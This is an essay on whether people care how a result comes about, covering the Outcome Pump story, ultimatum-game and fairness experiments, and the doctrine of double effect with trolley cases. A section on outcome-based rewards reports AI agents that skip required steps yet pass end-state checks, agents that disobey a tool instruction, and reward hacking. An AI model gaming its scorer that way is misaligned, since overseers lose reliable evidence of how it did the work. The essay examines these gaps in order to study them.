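# Caring how a result comes about: preferences over causal routes, and whether rewards for results can capture them

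## What it means to care about the route

People can judge two courses of events differently even when both end in the same state, for example because one involved fraud or went against someone's express refusal. Moral psychologists, economists, lawyers and philosophers have long studied such judgements. These judgements have recently begun to matter in practice to people who build AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by taking many steps on their own, because builders often train and test these agents only on the result.

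A story about a wish shows how a description of the result can go wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, imagines a person in a wheelchair whose aged mother is inside a burning building, and who owns a device called the Outcome Pump. The pump has no mind. It contains a small time machine that resets time unless a chosen event occurs, so that the only history anyone lives through is one in which the event happened. The user can also grade the possible futures by giving each a probability of reset. If P(x) is the ordinary probability of a future x, and ρ(x) the chance that the pump resets it, then the probability of living through x is proportional to

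P(x) × (1 − ρ(x)).

Yudkowsky imagines a fair coin with a 99% chance of a reset if it lands heads and a 1% chance if it lands tails. The resets change the odds from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

Because the pump can't take instructions in English, the user identifies the mother's body with a photograph and a scanner, and makes the reset probability fall as her distance from the centre of the building grows. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. Explosions are rare, and the formula shows how strongly the reset function must favour one to make it the likelier future. If rescue by firemen is a million times likelier than an explosion, the explosion's chance of escaping a reset must be more than a million times the rescue's. A function that keeps rewarding distance can produce that ratio, but one that rewarded only her being outside within twenty minutes would mostly select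 the ways out that were already common, which include falls as well as rescue by firemen. When Yudkowsky's user forbids explosions, the mother drops from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

Strictly, neither ending shows that the user cares about the route, because the mother is dead and the user wanted her alive. Yudkowsky's diagnosis is that the user foresees her death, dislikes that consequence, and so tries to forbid the event leading up to it. The wish left out most of what the user wanted from the result. (In a note of May 2024 Yudkowsky adds that the story is about how complex human values are, and that the pump is not an AI.) Later variants bring the mother out alive by worse means, but most of them also make the final state worse in some other way. In one, a giant purple monster carries her to safety and she is traumatised; in another, the family dog fetches a fireman and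 a car runs it over. In an exception, Yudkowsky asks whether the user would trade a convicted murderer's life for the mother's, and then whether it matters if the murderer dies trying to save her, out of goodness of heart. The mother lives and the murderer is dead in both versions, so anyone who ranks one above the other is responding to how the death came about.

The economist Amartya Sen calls the end state alone the *culmination outcome*, and the end state together with the process that led to it the *comprehensive outcome*. The two versions of the murderer's death have the same culmination outcome but different comprehensive outcomes. They differ in their *route*, the chain of events and actions by which an outcome comes about, including who acts, by what means and for what reason. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) gives the identity of the chooser as one feature of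 the process that preferences may respond to, and builds this into a formal account of maximising choice.

A *route-sensitive preference* is a preference between two courses of events that have the same culmination outcome. Write a course of events as a pair (r, x), where r is the route and x is the culmination outcome. A person has a route-sensitive preference if, for some x and some pair of routes r and r′, they rank (r, x) above (r′, x). A person who is indifferent between the two courses in every such pair cares only about results. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) models people as ranking rules, and their rankings of particular outcomes follow from their rankings of rules. The model can therefore describe someone who judges a procedure as well as what it yields.

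### Separating the route from what it causes and what it reveals

Much apparent concern for routes is concern for later results. Suppose a manager could draw up the holiday rota alone or consult the staff, and the rota would be the same either way. Staff who are not consulted may resent it, and some may leave. *Internal Pluralism* cites research on procedural justice according to which people's judgements of a process affect their trust and their willingness to comply. A manager who consults staff to gain their trust cares about a later result, and would stop consulting if imposing the rota produced just as much trust.

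A route can also matter as evidence. Suppose a drunk babysitter drives a child home and the child arrives unhurt. The parents never hire the babysitter again, partly because someone who drove drunk once may do it again. If the babysitter emigrated the next morning and never looked after a child again, that prediction would be useless, but most parents would presumably still be angry. This suggests that they are reacting to more than the risk of a repeat.

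Both cases suggest the same test, which is to vary only the route, keep the end state and all later effects fixed, and see whether the ranking changes. Later effects include memories, reputations, precedents, and whatever anyone will learn about the people involved and act on. If the ranking still changes, the preference is for the route itself. The babysitter case shows that a strict version of the test should also give both routes the same odds of harm, because the parents' remaining anger could be about the danger. Someone who judges acts by their likely results would share that anger without caring about routes for their own sake.

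Moral philosophers have long used a version of this method, called the "contrast strategy". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* illustrates it with a pair of cases that James Rachels devised in 1975. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to drown his cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and does not save him. The outcome and the motive are the same in both cases. Only the route differs, since Smith kills the boy and Jones fails to rescue him. Rachels judged Jones no better than Smith, so he thought this difference in route did not matter morally. Because the method tests only one pair of cases at a time, a critic can answer that malice this extreme obscures any difference the route makes, and that a pair with milder motives might reveal it.

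Experiments that ask people to imagine two routes with identical effects also depend on people believing that the effects are identical. In a well-known vignette, a brother and sister, Mark and Julie, have sex once, in secret, and the text makes clear that nobody is harmed. Most readers condemn them anyway, and continue to do so after an interviewer has rejected every reason that appeals to harm. Many psychologists took this as proof that moral judgement is driven by feeling. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) re-examined the vignette in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*. One doubt about it is that readers may not believe that no harm followed, in which case they are still judging consequences.

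### Four kinds of objection

People who accept a result and object to the route may be objecting to quite different things.

People may object to the means used to reach a result. For example, a fund-raiser collects 500 dollars for a hospital by describing a sick child who does not exist. A truthful appeal would have raised the same amount from the same donor, who never finds out about the lie. People object to the lie even though the hospital gets the same money either way.

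People may object to who or what made a decision. In Virginia, two parents could not agree who should get the better share of a divided holiday visit with their child, and Judge James Michael Shull settled it by tossing a coin in the courtroom. Either parent might have won the same share after a reasoned hearing. Shull said in his defence that he wanted the parents to settle the matter themselves, and to show them that his own award would be as random as a toss. Writing for the state's Supreme Court in *Judicial Inquiry and Review Commission of Virginia v. James Michael Shull*, Justice Barbara Keenan (2007) gave a reason about the route, that judges must decide on the evidence and the law, and a reason about later effects, that such conduct damages public confidence in the courts. The court removed Shull from office, though worse conduct in another hearing weighed heavily in that decision.

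People can also object that a result was accidental. Suppose a student makes two slips in a long calculation, but they cancel and the final figure is right. This objection is the closest to treating the route as evidence, because a method that works by luck will usually fail next time. But some teachers would withhold the marks even if the student never had to calculate anything again, reasoning that the student did not work out the answer, and that part of the objection passes the test.

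The last kind concerns a broken rule or a missing permission. In *Jacque v. Steenberg Homes* (Bablitch, 1997), a Wisconsin company had to deliver a mobile home in winter. The private road to the site had a sharp bend and was under up to seven feet of snow, so it was easier to cross a field belonging to Harvey and Lois Jacque. The Jacques refused permission several times and said that it was not a question of money. The company ploughed a path across their field and hauled the home through anyway. The jury awarded one dollar in nominal damages and 100,000 dollars as punishment. The trial judge struck out the larger sum, but the state's Supreme Court restored it.

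Bablitch's reasons are mixed in much the same way as Keenan's. Some concern consequences. Owners can eventually lose title to their land through repeated trespass, and the Jacques had already lost land worth over 10,000 dollars to other neighbours in that way. A small fine would not deter the company, and owners who cannot rely on the courts may take matters into their own hands. Other reasons concern the right to say no, whatever the consequences. Bablitch uses an old English judge's example of a man who paces before a gentleman's dining-room window and then offers a halfpenny for "the full extent of the mischief". Bablitch also calls the violation of the right an "actual harm" in itself. If the violation is counted as a harm, the two deliveries no longer have the same outcome, and the objection to the route has become an objection to a result.

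One act can draw several of these objections at once, but they need separating because assessing each one takes different information. The fund-raiser's letter is enough to show the lie. It may be impossible to tell from the court order whether a coin or a judge decided the holiday visit. The student's luck can be seen only in the working. Even a complete film of the lorry crossing the Jacques' field would not settle whether they had agreed to it.

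### Rewards, trajectories and records

Reinforcement learning is a way of training an agent by trial and score. In the notation that Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses, the agent meets a state *s*, takes an action *a* and receives a *reward* *r*, which is a number. Its policy, π, is its way of choosing actions, and training adjusts the policy so that the rewards add up to more. For an agent built on a language model, the states are typically conversations, files and databases, and the actions are messages and calls to software tools. The *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states and actions in one attempt at a task:

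τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T).

The last state, s_T, corresponds to the culmination outcome. The rest of the trajectory corresponds to the route, except that it lists what the agent did but not why, so an observer has to infer the reasons.

The scorer, a person or another program, seldom sees all of τ. The *record* is the part the scorer sees and can base a reward on. An *outcome reward* is a training score that depends only on the final result, such as 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. A *process reward* depends on the steps taken, whether or not they led to success.

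Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CXBench*, a test of AI agents in customer service, give an example in which the two scores differ. A customer asks a bank to dispute an unauthorised transaction, and two agents file the same dispute. Under an American rule, a bank that wants written confirmation of a spoken complaint must tell the customer so at the time and supply the address. Only one agent does this, but both pass a check of the final state. Yu and colleagues therefore judge each run twice, once on the final state of the bank's files and once on the recorded conversation and tool calls. They call a run that passes the first check and fails the second a *false-pass*.

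The missing notice is not a pure case of route-sensitivity, since a customer who never hears of the requirement may fail to confirm and be harmed later. This makes no difference to a scorer who reads only the filed dispute, because that record shows neither later harms nor wrongs along the way. Records can also be partial in other ways. In CXBench, the simulated customer reads the agent's messages and draft forms but not its tool calls, so a scorer with the same view would miss anything the agent did out of the customer's sight.

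*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) finds that well-known tests of agents in software repair, web navigation and customer service all prioritize whether the agent reached the correct end state. One such test checks the final database and the agent's closing message. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes agents in that test that were told to use a calculator tool but did the addition themselves, writing out that $248 and $259 make $507. Because the sum is correct, the test can still pass the run.

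Suppose a person is content with what an agent achieved but objects to how it did so. Can an agent rewarded only for results be made to respect that objection? This breaks into four questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next. Can anyone write the objection into a reward at all? Can the scorer see the part of the route that the objection concerns? Does the agent learn the distinction the scorer intended, or a habit that happened to match it during training? Does the distinction survive optimisation, the continued search for higher scores? Optimisation sometimes ends in *reward hacking*, where an agent gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend and would reject.

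## Evidence that people value how a result came about

Economists test whether people care how a result came about by running laboratory experiments that keep the division of money the same and change only how it was reached. Much of this work uses the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze introduced in 1982. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money. The other, the responder, accepts or rejects the division, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. *Theories of Fairness and Reciprocity* (Fehr and Schmidt, 2000) reports that across hundreds of experiments responders rejected offers of less than a fifth of the sum with a probability of 0.4 to 0.6, whereas a responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer.

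These rejections do not yet show that responders care about the route, because someone who simply dislikes unequal results would also turn down a small share. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had published a model of such a person in 1999. In that model, a responder who gets 2 while the proposer gets 8 has a utility of

2 − α(8 − 2) = 2 − 6α,

where α measures how much the responder minds being behind. Rejection yields 0, so the responder accepts if α is below 1/3. The formula contains only the two payoffs, so the model predicts the same decision whatever else the proposer could have offered.

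### The same offer beside different alternatives

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, tested that prediction with a smaller version of the game. The proposer has 10 units of money and chooses between two divisions. One is always 8/2, which gives the proposer 8 and the responder 2. Depending on the game, the other is 5/5, 2/8, 10/0, or a second 8/2 that leaves the proposer no real choice. A handbook chapter by Fehr and Schmidt (2006) reports that 45% of responders rejected 8/2 when the proposer could have offered 5/5, compared with 9% when the only alternative was 10/0.

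The size of the gap varies between groups of people. Matthias Sutter found that almost 28% of responders rejected 8/2 when the alternative was 10/0. Güney and Newell (2013), in *Fairness overrides reputation*, ran all four games with 50 psychology students in Sydney, who played for real money. The students rejected 8/2 in 60% of cases when the alternative was 5/5, 42% when it was 2/8, 18% when it was 10/0, and 14% when the proposer had no choice.

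Every responder in these games chooses between 8/2 and nothing for anyone (0/0). Suppose a responder is indifferent between two routes r and r′, whichever result they lead to. Then (r, 8/2) is as good as (r′, 8/2), and (r, 0/0) is as good as (r′, 0/0). A responder with consistent rankings who rejects 8/2 after r must therefore also reject it after r′. Güney and Newell had the same 50 students play all four games. Thirty rejected 8/2 beside 5/5 and only nine rejected it beside 10/0. At least 21 students therefore changed their answer when only the alternative changed, so they were not indifferent between the routes.

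It is less clear whether they resented a proposer who chose to be greedy or only compared the 2 units on offer with the 5 they could have had, which requires no thought about the proposer. In *There's Something about a Fair Split*, Radke, Güroğlu and de Bruijn (2012) separated these explanations by letting a computer choose between the divisions in some rounds. They told their 50 participants that a real person's pay still depended on the answer in those rounds, so a rejection cost the proposer just as much. When a person had picked 8/2 over 5/5, participants rejected it 52.0% of the time, compared with 42.5% when the computer had picked it.

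In a second experiment with 45 people, Güney and Newell also had a computer choose the offer in some rounds instead of the proposer. The table gives the percentage of 8/2 offers that responders rejected in each case. Its last column combines the rounds in which a person chose with those in which the computer did.

| Alternative to 8/2 | Güney and Newell, proposer chooses | Güney and Newell, proposer does not choose | Radke and colleagues, combined |
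|---|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 60 | 37 | 47.3 |
| 2/8 | 42 | 33 | 39.3 |
| 10/0 | 18 | 15 | 18.6 |
| 8/2 (no choice) | 14 | 22 | 22.3 |

In Güney and Newell's results, taking away the proposer's choice roughly halves the gap between the 5/5 and 10/0 games, from 42 points to 22. The part that disappears is a reaction to what the proposer did. It is harder to call the rest a preference about the route, since a division that a computer could have picked but didn't is not an event in the chain that led to the result. Plain disappointment can't explain it either. A responder who might have had 8 has more to be disappointed about than one who might have had 5, but responders in both studies rejected 8/2 less often when the alternative was 2/8 than when it was 5/5. They seem to make some allowance for how unfair the 2/8 alternative would have been to the proposer.

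*Ultimatum game* (2023) instead explains rejection as a rational punishment based on regret, with no role for fairness. The unchosen offer still matters in this account, though for a different reason, so the account does not support a model that contains only the final payoffs.

### Offers that nobody meant

*When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair* (Blount, 1995) was the first study to compare offers from a proposer with offers from a random device or a neutral third party. Responders would accept substantially less from the random device than from the proposer, but no less from the third party, even though a third party gains nothing from a low offer and so shows no greed to punish. Fehr and Schmidt suspect that the study's design affected the results. In two of the three treatments, participants had to decide in both roles before they knew which role would count, and in one treatment the experimenters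 secretly wrote the offers themselves and paid everyone a flat fee.

Later experiments without these flaws gave clearer results. Theo Offerman found that people were 67% more likely to cut another player's payoff after an intentional low offer than after a low offer from a computer. Of all these designs, the one by John Kagel, Chung Kim and Donald Moser comes closest to changing only the reason for an act. They kept a human proposer throughout and varied only what the proposer knew. Their players divided 100 chips, and in one treatment each chip was worth three times as much to the proposer as to the responder, so an equal split of the money required giving the responder 75 chips. Responders rejected unequal splits much more often if they knew that the proposer was aware of this difference.

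Some responders also punish when it doesn't narrow the gap between the players. In an experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, rejecting an offer of 8 units for the proposer and 2 for the responder took 2 units from each, leaving 6 and 0. Of the responders, 19% still rejected the offer, giving up all they had to hurt the proposer. Under the usual rules, 56% rejected it. But Fehr and Schmidt point out that the wish to hurt the proposer might come from the unequal offer itself and not from the proposer's motive.

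These people are probably not protecting a reputation. The players are anonymous and meet only once, so looking tough brings them no real benefit. Some researchers reply that people don't fully believe this, and carry over habits from ordinary life, where others usually find out and usually come back. There is some evidence for this, as people in another money game gave more when the computer screen showed a picture of eyes. Güney and Newell tested the idea with a version in which 96 players did meet repeatedly and could build reputations. Rejections of 8/2 beside 5/5 averaged 52%, no higher than in the anonymous game. When the proposer had no choice, rejections averaged 49%, compared with 14% in the anonymous version. So people do respond to a real chance of building a reputation, which makes it unlikely that they were imagining one in the anonymous games. The comparison is rough because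 it is between different groups of people, and the 49% averages results that ranged from 17% to 74%.

Learning about the other person is harder to rule out as an explanation. Someone who passes over an equal split has probably revealed that they are selfish or spiteful, and David Levine's model explains rejections as a hostile response to a spiteful person. In a single anonymous round, the responder can't use this knowledge to avoid the proposer or warn anyone, so it lacks the practical value that such knowledge had for the parents of the child with the drunk babysitter. But the responder may still be punishing the proposer's bad character rather than the choice. Fehr and Schmidt leave this open, and write of a wish to punish "unfair intentions or unfair types".

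People punish bad intentions more reliably than they reward good ones. James Cox compared a game in which one player trusts another with money to a game in which the experimenter hands out the same amounts. Players returned about a third more when the other player had trusted them. Kevin McCabe, Mary Rigdon and Vernon Smith found that two-thirds of players returned a kind move when the first player had chosen to make it, but only one-third did when the first player had been forced to. Gary Bolton, Jordi Brandts and Axel Ockenfels, however, found no extra reward for deliberate kindness. Fehr and Schmidt conclude that people's kindness depends more on equality and the total to be shared than on anyone's intentions.

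### Pay that comes from luck and pay that comes from merit

In an ultimatum game, the person who rejects a bad offer is also the person who received it, so the rejection can express personal resentment. Economists avoid this by asking outsiders to divide money between strangers.

In *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden recruited workers from an online labour market for short assignments and matched them in pairs. One worker in each pair provisionally got 6 dollars and the other got nothing. An outside "spectator" then decided whether to move any of the money between them, and the workers were paid accordingly. The spectators were 1,000 Americans and 1,000 Norwegians, each randomly assigned to one of three conditions. In the luck condition, a lottery decided who got the 6 dollars. In the merit condition, the more productive worker got the money. The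 cost condition also used a lottery, but for every 2 dollars the spectator took from one worker, the other received only 1.

The experimenters scored the inequality of each final division from 0 (equal shares) to 1 (one worker had everything). *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) reports that inequality was higher in the merit condition than in the luck condition, by about 0.20 in the United States and about 0.15 in Norway. With 6 dollars to share, a difference of 0.20 means the gap between the two workers' pay was 1.20 dollars wider. The cost of redistribution had no significant effect in the United States and only a weakly significant one in Norway. Americans accepted much more inequality overall, with an average score of 0.43, compared with 0.24 for Norwegians.

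This design rules out more alternative explanations than the ultimatum game does. The spectators had no money at stake, never met the workers and could not gain a reputation with them. They also could not encourage anyone to work harder, because the workers learned how their pay would be decided only after they had finished. Spectators might still have followed a general rule that good work should be rewarded, learned in settings where the rule does improve results. The two cases also differ in more than money, because a worker who produced more may have tried harder. A spectator who gave that worker more may have been compensating for the effort. To that extent, the workers did not end in the same state, even if they had the same amount of money.

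In *Fairness Across the World*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in September 2026. Worldwide, people accept considerably more inequality when it comes from merit than when it comes from luck. They also accept significantly more when redistribution is costly, but this effect is much smaller. The difference between luck and merit is larger in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, where people accept less inequality from luck and more from merit than people elsewhere do.

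Countries disagree mainly about luck. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press release about the published article, reports that most people in China and India opposed redistributing gains that came from chance. The researchers sort people into three groups. Egalitarians divide the money equally whatever its source. Meritocrats accept inequality that comes from performance but not from luck, and libertarians accept both. The meritocratic view is most common in the West, but far from universal there. In the earlier experiment, an estimated 37.5% of Americans and 42.5% of Norwegians held it.

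These shares are population estimates, because each American or Norwegian spectator made only one decision and nobody was observed responding to both luck and merit. The researchers took the share who accepted inequality due to merit and subtracted the share who accepted inequality due to luck. This method is accurate only if nearly everyone who accepts inequality due to luck would also accept inequality due to merit, which seems plausible but is an assumption.

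People other than meritocrats also care about the route. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that whether people are entitled to what they hold depends on its history. Their holdings are just if they acquired them justly or received them by voluntary transfer from someone entitled to them, and past injustices require amends. Nozick contrasted such *historical principles* with *end-result principles*, which judge a distribution by how much people have, regardless of how they got it. In his best-known example, a society starts from whatever distribution the reader thinks just. A million people then each choose to pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with 250,000 dollars. Nozick asks how the new distribution could be unjust if everyone was entitled to the money they paid.

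A follower of Nozick might let the lottery winner keep the 6 dollars because nobody cheated, but demand them back if the winner had rigged the draw. In the experiment's luck and merit conditions, this person would act just like someone who never asks where money comes from. A condition in which the 6 dollars were stolen would be needed to distinguish the two. The opposition to redistributing lottery winnings in China and India is therefore no evidence that people there care only about results. Meritocrats also look at history, but they want pay to track performance, and Nozick rejected any requirement that holdings fit such a pattern. His claim is about what justice requires, so a survey can't establish or refute it.

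### Having a say

People may also care about a route because they took part in it. In *Introducing Procedural Utility* (2004), Bruno Frey, Matthias Benz and Alois Stutzer argue that people get well-being from how decisions are made, over and above what the decisions bring them. They call this additional well-being *procedural utility*. Part of their evidence is that self-employed people report more satisfaction with their work than employees with similar incomes and hours.

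Switzerland provides a better test because its cantons differ in how much citizens can decide by popular vote. Frey and Stutzer found that people in cantons with stronger voting rights are more satisfied with their lives. Better policies could explain this, but foreign residents, who live under the same policies and can't vote, gain less from living in these cantons than citizens do. The difference suggests that people value the right to take part in itself. Still, foreigners differ from citizens in many ways, and policies made by voters may suit voters better. Surveys also can't hold later effects fixed, as laboratory experiments can.

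Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz tried to do so in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014). In their experiment, a principal could make a decision about a joint project or hand it over to an agent. Whoever decided also chose how much effort to put in, and more effort made the project more likely to succeed. The principal stated the lowest effort from the agent at which they would hand over the decision. At that level, the principal should be indifferent between keeping control and giving it up.

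Each of the two options amounts to a lottery over payoffs for both players. Later in the experiment, the researchers presented the same lotteries to the principals again, without any decision attached, and measured how much sure money each was worth to them. If principals cared only about payoffs, the two lotteries should have been worth the same. Most principals placed a higher value on the lottery that came from handing over control. This means they had demanded better odds before letting someone else decide, and had been willing to give up expected earnings to keep control.

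The comparison controls for attitudes to risk and concern for the agent's pay, because the same person values both lotteries and each includes both players' payoffs. It also leaves little room for reputation to affect the choices. It can't show whether principals liked deciding or disliked being subject to someone else's decision. This does not matter much for whether people will pay for one route over another with the payoffs held fixed, since both motives concern who decides.

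### How goods are made

Shoppers also consider how a product was made, for example when they ask whether a worker was underage or a hen was caged. Psychologists have looked most closely at the word "natural". In *The Meaning of "Natural"* (2005), Paul Rozin asked Americans to rate how natural various things were before and after a change. The ratings depended more on what had been done to a thing than on what it contained. Inserting a single gene from another species lowered the ratings more than domestication did, though domestication has changed the genes and bodies of plants and animals far more.

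Rating a food as more natural doesn't show that someone prefers it, and people may want natural food because they think it is safer. Rozin and colleagues addressed this in a 2004 study by telling participants that the natural and artificial versions were equally healthy, or even chemically identical. Most of those who preferred the natural version still preferred it. As with the story of Mark and Julie, the result depends on whether participants believed what they were told. Someone who suspects that chemists have missed something will still choose the natural version for health reasons.

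In *Preferences for Processes* (2004), the lawyer Douglas Kysar asked how governments should respond to such preferences. Regulators and trade lawyers often distinguish between a product and the process used to make it, and treat concerns about the process as irrelevant if the product is physically the same. At the time, for example, American food regulators did not require a label on food just because it was genetically modified, because they held that such food did not differ materially from other food. Kysar argued that the distinction can't justify ignoring what consumers want, because many of them care how products are made for reasons that are neither confused nor about their own health.

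Many of those reasons concern results for someone other than the buyer. The United States banned Mexican tuna because of the number of dolphins that died in the nets, and in 1991 an international trade panel found against the ban. The dolphins' deaths don't change what is in the tin, but a shopper who buys another brand to save dolphins still cares about an outcome. A preference for the route alone would have to survive when the choice has no further effects. Someone comes closer to having such a preference if they refuse to wear a grandmother's fur coat, knowing that the animals died sixty years ago and that nobody will see the coat or make another because of it.

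## Harm used as a means and harm as a side effect

Many people think it matters whether a death was part of someone's plan or only followed from it, even when the same number of people die. A harm is a *means* if the plan works through it, and a *side effect* if the plan would work without it. Philosophers often illustrate the difference with two bomber pilots. One destroys an arms factory, knowing the blast will kill civilians living beside it. The other kills civilians to demoralize the enemy. Suppose both raids kill the same number of civilians and shorten the war equally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, people widely judge the first raid permissible and the second not.

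The *doctrine of double effect* tries to explain such judgements. It grew out of a passage in which the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas defends killing in self-defence. Aquinas argues that one act can have two effects, and that self-defence can both save the defender's life and kill the attacker. He considers the act lawful if the defender intends only to save their own life and uses no more violence than necessary.

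### The conditions of double effect

Under Joseph Mangan's 1949 version of the doctrine, an act with both a good and a bad effect is permissible only if it meets four conditions.

The act itself must be good or at least neutral. Bombing an arms factory in a just war may meet this condition, but on the traditional Catholic view, lying under oath never does, however much good comes of it.

The agent must intend the good effect and not the bad one. A pilot who volunteers for the factory raid because a personal enemy lives next door breaks this condition, even if the raid goes exactly as it would have with another pilot.

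The bad effect must not be the means to the good one. The factory raid meets this condition because arms production would stop even if the houses were empty. The terror raid does not, because the deaths are supposed to bring about the surrender.

Finally, the agent must have a serious enough reason for allowing the bad effect, so the doctrine does not excuse every harm that the agent merely foresaw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor who treats kidney stone pain with a lethal dose of morphine, which the doctrine would not excuse. Many writers add that the agent must try to keep the harm small. Michael Walzer argues that soldiers must accept extra risk, or give up part of the benefit, to spare civilians.

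Traditional Catholic versions of the doctrine of double effect forbid killing an innocent person as a means, whatever the benefit. Secular versions usually hold only that a benefit large enough to justify a harm as a side effect may be too small to justify the same harm as a means. On these weaker versions, killing one person as a means might be wrong if it saved five people but permissible if it saved a million.

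If the factory and the houses stand close together, the two pilots could drop identical bombs on the same spot, and a film of the raid would not show which pilot was which. But if the civilians had left the night before, only the first pilot would still have had a reason to fly. An observer therefore has to know each pilot's plan, as well as what happened, to apply the doctrine.

### Switch, Footbridge and Loop

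The best-known test cases are the runaway trolley, which Philippa Foot invented in 1967, and its variants, most of which come from *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985). In the case now called Switch, a trolley is heading for five workmen who can't get off the track. A bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one workman instead. In Footbridge, the bystander stands on a bridge above the track beside a very large man, and can save the five only by pushing him over the rail so that his body stops the trolley. In both cases, acting kills one person and saves five. Thomson thought the bystander may throw the switch, but everyone she asked said nobody may push the man.

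One way to tell whether an agent uses someone is to imagine that the person vanishes just before the agent acts. In Switch, the bystander would still save the five by sending the trolley down the empty side track. In Footbridge, the five would die because the bystander needs the man's body to stop the trolley.

In Loop, the side track bends round and rejoins the main track, so a trolley that went all the way round would hit the five from the other side. The one man on the loop is heavy enough to stop it before then. If he weren't there, turning the trolley would save nobody, so the bystander uses him, by the same test that rules out the push. But the bystander does exactly what the bystander in Switch does, and the trolley kills the man in the same way. Thomson could not believe that an extra stretch of track made a major moral difference, and concluded that turning the trolley is permissible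 in Loop too. If she is right, an act can use someone as a means and still be permissible.

Defenders of double effect can answer that the extra track matters, because it changes what the man's death contributes, and that turning the trolley in Loop is wrong. Frances Kamm instead distinguishes what people do *in order to* bring something about from what they do *because* it will happen. The bystander turns the trolley to remove the threat in front of the five. This creates a new threat from behind, which the man's body happens to remove. The bystander would not turn the trolley if the man weren't there, but need not turn it in order to hit him. Similarly, someone might give a party to have fun, and do so only because the guests will help clean up afterwards, but not in order to get the house cleaned. A critic can reply that a bystander who sees the whole layout has knowingly chosen a plan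 that works only if the trolley hits the man.

Thomson also discusses a case of Foot's in which the harm is only a side effect. Doctors can save five patients by making a gas, but the process releases lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient, whom they can't move. The five would live just as well if that room were empty. Thomson nonetheless thought it plainly wrong to make the gas.

Thomson's own solution does not depend on the agent's intentions. It lets people redirect an existing threat from five people to one, provided that the steps they take don't themselves infringe that one person's rights. The doctors fail this test because they create a new threat. The bystander on the bridge redirects an existing one, but does it by toppling a man over a rail, which would infringe his rights even if he landed unhurt. Switch and Loop both pass, because turning a trolley towards someone would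 not infringe his rights if it missed him. Thomson admitted that she could not say clearly why there should be an exemption for existing threats. She later changed her mind about Switch as well, arguing in 2008 that the bystander may not turn the trolley.

These accounts require different information about the route. Double effect depends on the agent's plan, while Thomson's rule depends on what the agent did and on the other person's rights. An observer who knew those rights could therefore apply Thomson's rule without knowing what the agent was thinking.

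### The order of approval across 42 countries

Thomson relied on her own judgement and that of people she asked. The largest survey of the three cases is *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020). It used Moral Machine, a website built to study the ethics of self-driving cars, which also offered visitors the traditional trolley cases. About 70,000 people, answering in ten languages, saw Switch, Loop and Footbridge in random order and said in each case what a man in blue should do. The last column of the table gives the share who said he should sacrifice the one, averaged across countries.

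| Case | Would the five live if the one had vanished? | Does the agent push anyone? | Average endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Yes | No | 81% |
| Loop | No | No | 72% |
| Footbridge | No | Yes | 51% |

The order was the same in every country. Because every participant answered all three questions, the averages imply a minimum share who answered differently from one case to another. In the average country, at least 30% must have approved of the sacrifice in Switch but rejected it in Footbridge, and at least 9% must have approved of it in Switch but rejected it in Loop. All three cases offered the same two end states, one death or five. People who cared only about the end state would have given the same answer in all three, unless they doubted some detail of the story, such as whether a man's body can stop a trolley.

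The participants chose to visit the website, and Awad and colleagues estimate that a third of them were young, college-educated men. The approval percentages are therefore less trustworthy than the ranking of the dilemmas. Approval of Footbridge-type sacrifices has risen over recent decades and is roughly 45 to 60% among people born after 1990, so a young sample would raise the 51% figure. The gap between Switch and Loop is also small enough for ordinary studies to miss. An earlier project covering 19 countries found a clear gap in only 11, and in two countries the difference was slightly reversed.

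Approval falls by 9 points from Switch to Loop, where the man's death becomes necessary to the plan. It falls by another 21 points from Loop to Footbridge, although the man is necessary in both. If people were applying only the doctrine of double effect, the whole drop should come between Switch and Loop.

### How much depends on pushing

*The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition* (Feltz and May, 2017) combines 101 published and unpublished studies, with 24,058 participants in total, to measure the effect of the means distinction. The studies collected answers in different ways, so Feltz and May analysed them in three groups. Their most quoted figure, a standardised difference of 0.87, comes from 40 studies in which separate groups of people rated the two kinds of harm on a scale. A standardised difference is the gap between two average ratings divided by the typical spread of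 the ratings. If the ratings follow a bell curve, 0.87 means that the average rating of a harm as a side effect is more lenient than about 81% of the ratings of the same harm as a means.

Feltz and May call the overall difference "small" in their summary and "medium to large" in their discussion. By the usual convention, a difference above 0.8 is large. The difference was 0.99 in studies where the agent made bodily contact with the victim in the means case. In studies without contact it was 0.41, with a margin of error from 0.02 to 0.80, and "small" is a fairer description of that result. Where people simply approved or disapproved, the odds of approval without contact were 2.2 times as high for a side effect as for a means. With contact, the paper gives a ratio of 19, but the margin of error and test statistic beside it fit a ratio of about 7, so the 19 is probably a mistake.

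Man-in-Front, a variant of Loop, offers a cleaner comparison. A boulder behind the man on the loop would stop the trolley if he weren't there, so his death is a side effect. The two cases are otherwise the same, and neither involves pushing anyone. John Mikhail found that 62% of people approved of turning the trolley in Man-in-Front and 48% in Loop, and Marc Hauser and colleagues found 72% and 56%. Two later studies found no difference, with approval at 89% for each case in one study and 77% for each in the other. Feltz and May think studies like these were too small to detect a weak effect.

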